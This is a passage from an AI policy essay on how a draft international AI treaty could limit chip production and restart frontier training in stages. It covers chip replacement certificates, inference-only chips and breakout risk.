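The draft treaty does not require such a limit. The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book on superintelligence, publishes notes to a version of Article VI, the article on chip production. According to the notes, factories could continue to make AI chips under monitoring because the chips have large benefits. A complete ban on new AI chips is only an alternative if monitoring or anti-smuggling measures prove infeasible. Scher and colleagues separately mention that governments could add a cap on production.

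Monitoring would be feasible because few companies make the parts. TSMC fabricates around 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips, two or three companies dominate the fast memory, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow new chips from these factories to monitored facilities, but the stock of chips could still grow by 30% a year or more without breaking any rule.

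The notes address the longer-term danger from factories. Countries in the treaty would normally get approval to buy AI chips from one another, but approval to buy chip-making equipment would not be presumed. Chips typically last only a few years, while a factory can keep making them for much longer. Without the stricter rules for equipment, a country might join the treaty, build its own chip industry with foreign equipment, and then withdraw. The rules would slow the building of factories in countries that have none, but they would do little about existing factories.

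Governments could prevent growth simply by letting owners buy a new chip only when they destroy an old one. The draft already provides for supervised destruction and a certificate for each chip, so the certificate could serve as permission to buy a replacement. Governments should measure replacements by speed, because owners who exchanged each H100 for a Rubin would multiply their 8-bit computing power by almost nine without adding a chip. Replacing four million worn-out H100s at equal 8-bit speed would require only about 460,000 Rubins a year.

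Customers might notice little difference at first. If the company in Dean and Larsen's example stopped its research and used those chips for inference, it could serve about four times as many requests. It would then run out of capacity in about five years if demand grew by 30% a year, or in two if demand doubled annually. After that, companies would have to ration access or charge more, and governments could allow extra chips if they judged the benefits large enough.

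Chip makers would resist, since replacement orders would use only a small part of their present capacity. They could switch some lines to phone chips, which use some of the same processes, and switch them back after the pause. A limit on new AI chips would therefore slow the growth of factories without destroying the ability to make the chips. It would also make the treaty less attractive, because the notes list the right to make and own AI chips as a reason to join. China would have particular reason to object if the limit froze its stock well below America's. Letting China expand while the United States let some of its older chips wear out might be easier to negotiate, though American companies probably wouldn't welcome it.

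### Chips that only run models

Governments might allow more new chips if those chips were useless for training. Manufacturers could leave out the fast links between pods, or build chips with fast memory but little computing power, which would suit generating answers better than processing large batches of training text. In the most restrictive design, the manufacturer would build the weights of one approved model permanently into the circuits, so the chip could run that model but not train another.

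Income from inference spent on these designs would add little to the size of a training run. The designs would also lengthen breakout time, since a government that abandoned the agreement could not remove the limits by reconnecting cables. The less restrictive versions are less dependable, since slow links between pods cannot stop training inside a single pod. A model fixed in the chip would be hard to repair, so the chip would need some rewritable memory for safety patches, and inspectors would have to control what went into it.

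Inference-only chips could still help with the final stage of a restart. In reinforcement learning, they could generate the attempts while general-purpose chips updated the weights. A chip with fixed weights would be much less useful for this because the model has to change after every round, but it could still produce worked solutions to train a successor. The factories could also return to making ordinary AI chips once the pause ended. Specialized chips are therefore worth having for new capacity, but governments would still need to limit production.

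### Restarting in steps

If the pause ends by agreement, governments could raise the cap on training compute threefold every six months instead of allowing the largest possible runs immediately. Outside researchers could test the resulting models before each increase. Going from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP would take seven increases and at least three years. Even if companies already had enough chips for the largest run, researchers would still get the intermediate models that proponents of the overhang objection expect them to miss.

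Governments would also have to limit total research computing, because a company that had expanded throughout the pause could otherwise use its spare chips to try hundreds of new methods under each cap.

Belrose doubts that governments could lift a pause gradually, because pressure to lift it as soon as possible would grow as countries outside the agreement caught up. Indebted companies with idle chips would add to this pressure. A timetable agreed at the start might help, especially if each stage depended on published tests and neither country could skip one without the other's consent. Companies would then know roughly when they could expand again and have less reason to stockpile chips for a sudden race.

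A timetable offers no protection if the United States or China abandons the agreement. The country that left could train as large a model as its chips allowed, and the other would probably feel forced to follow. Limits on new chips would then matter most, because they would still restrict the size of the first training runs after the caps ended.
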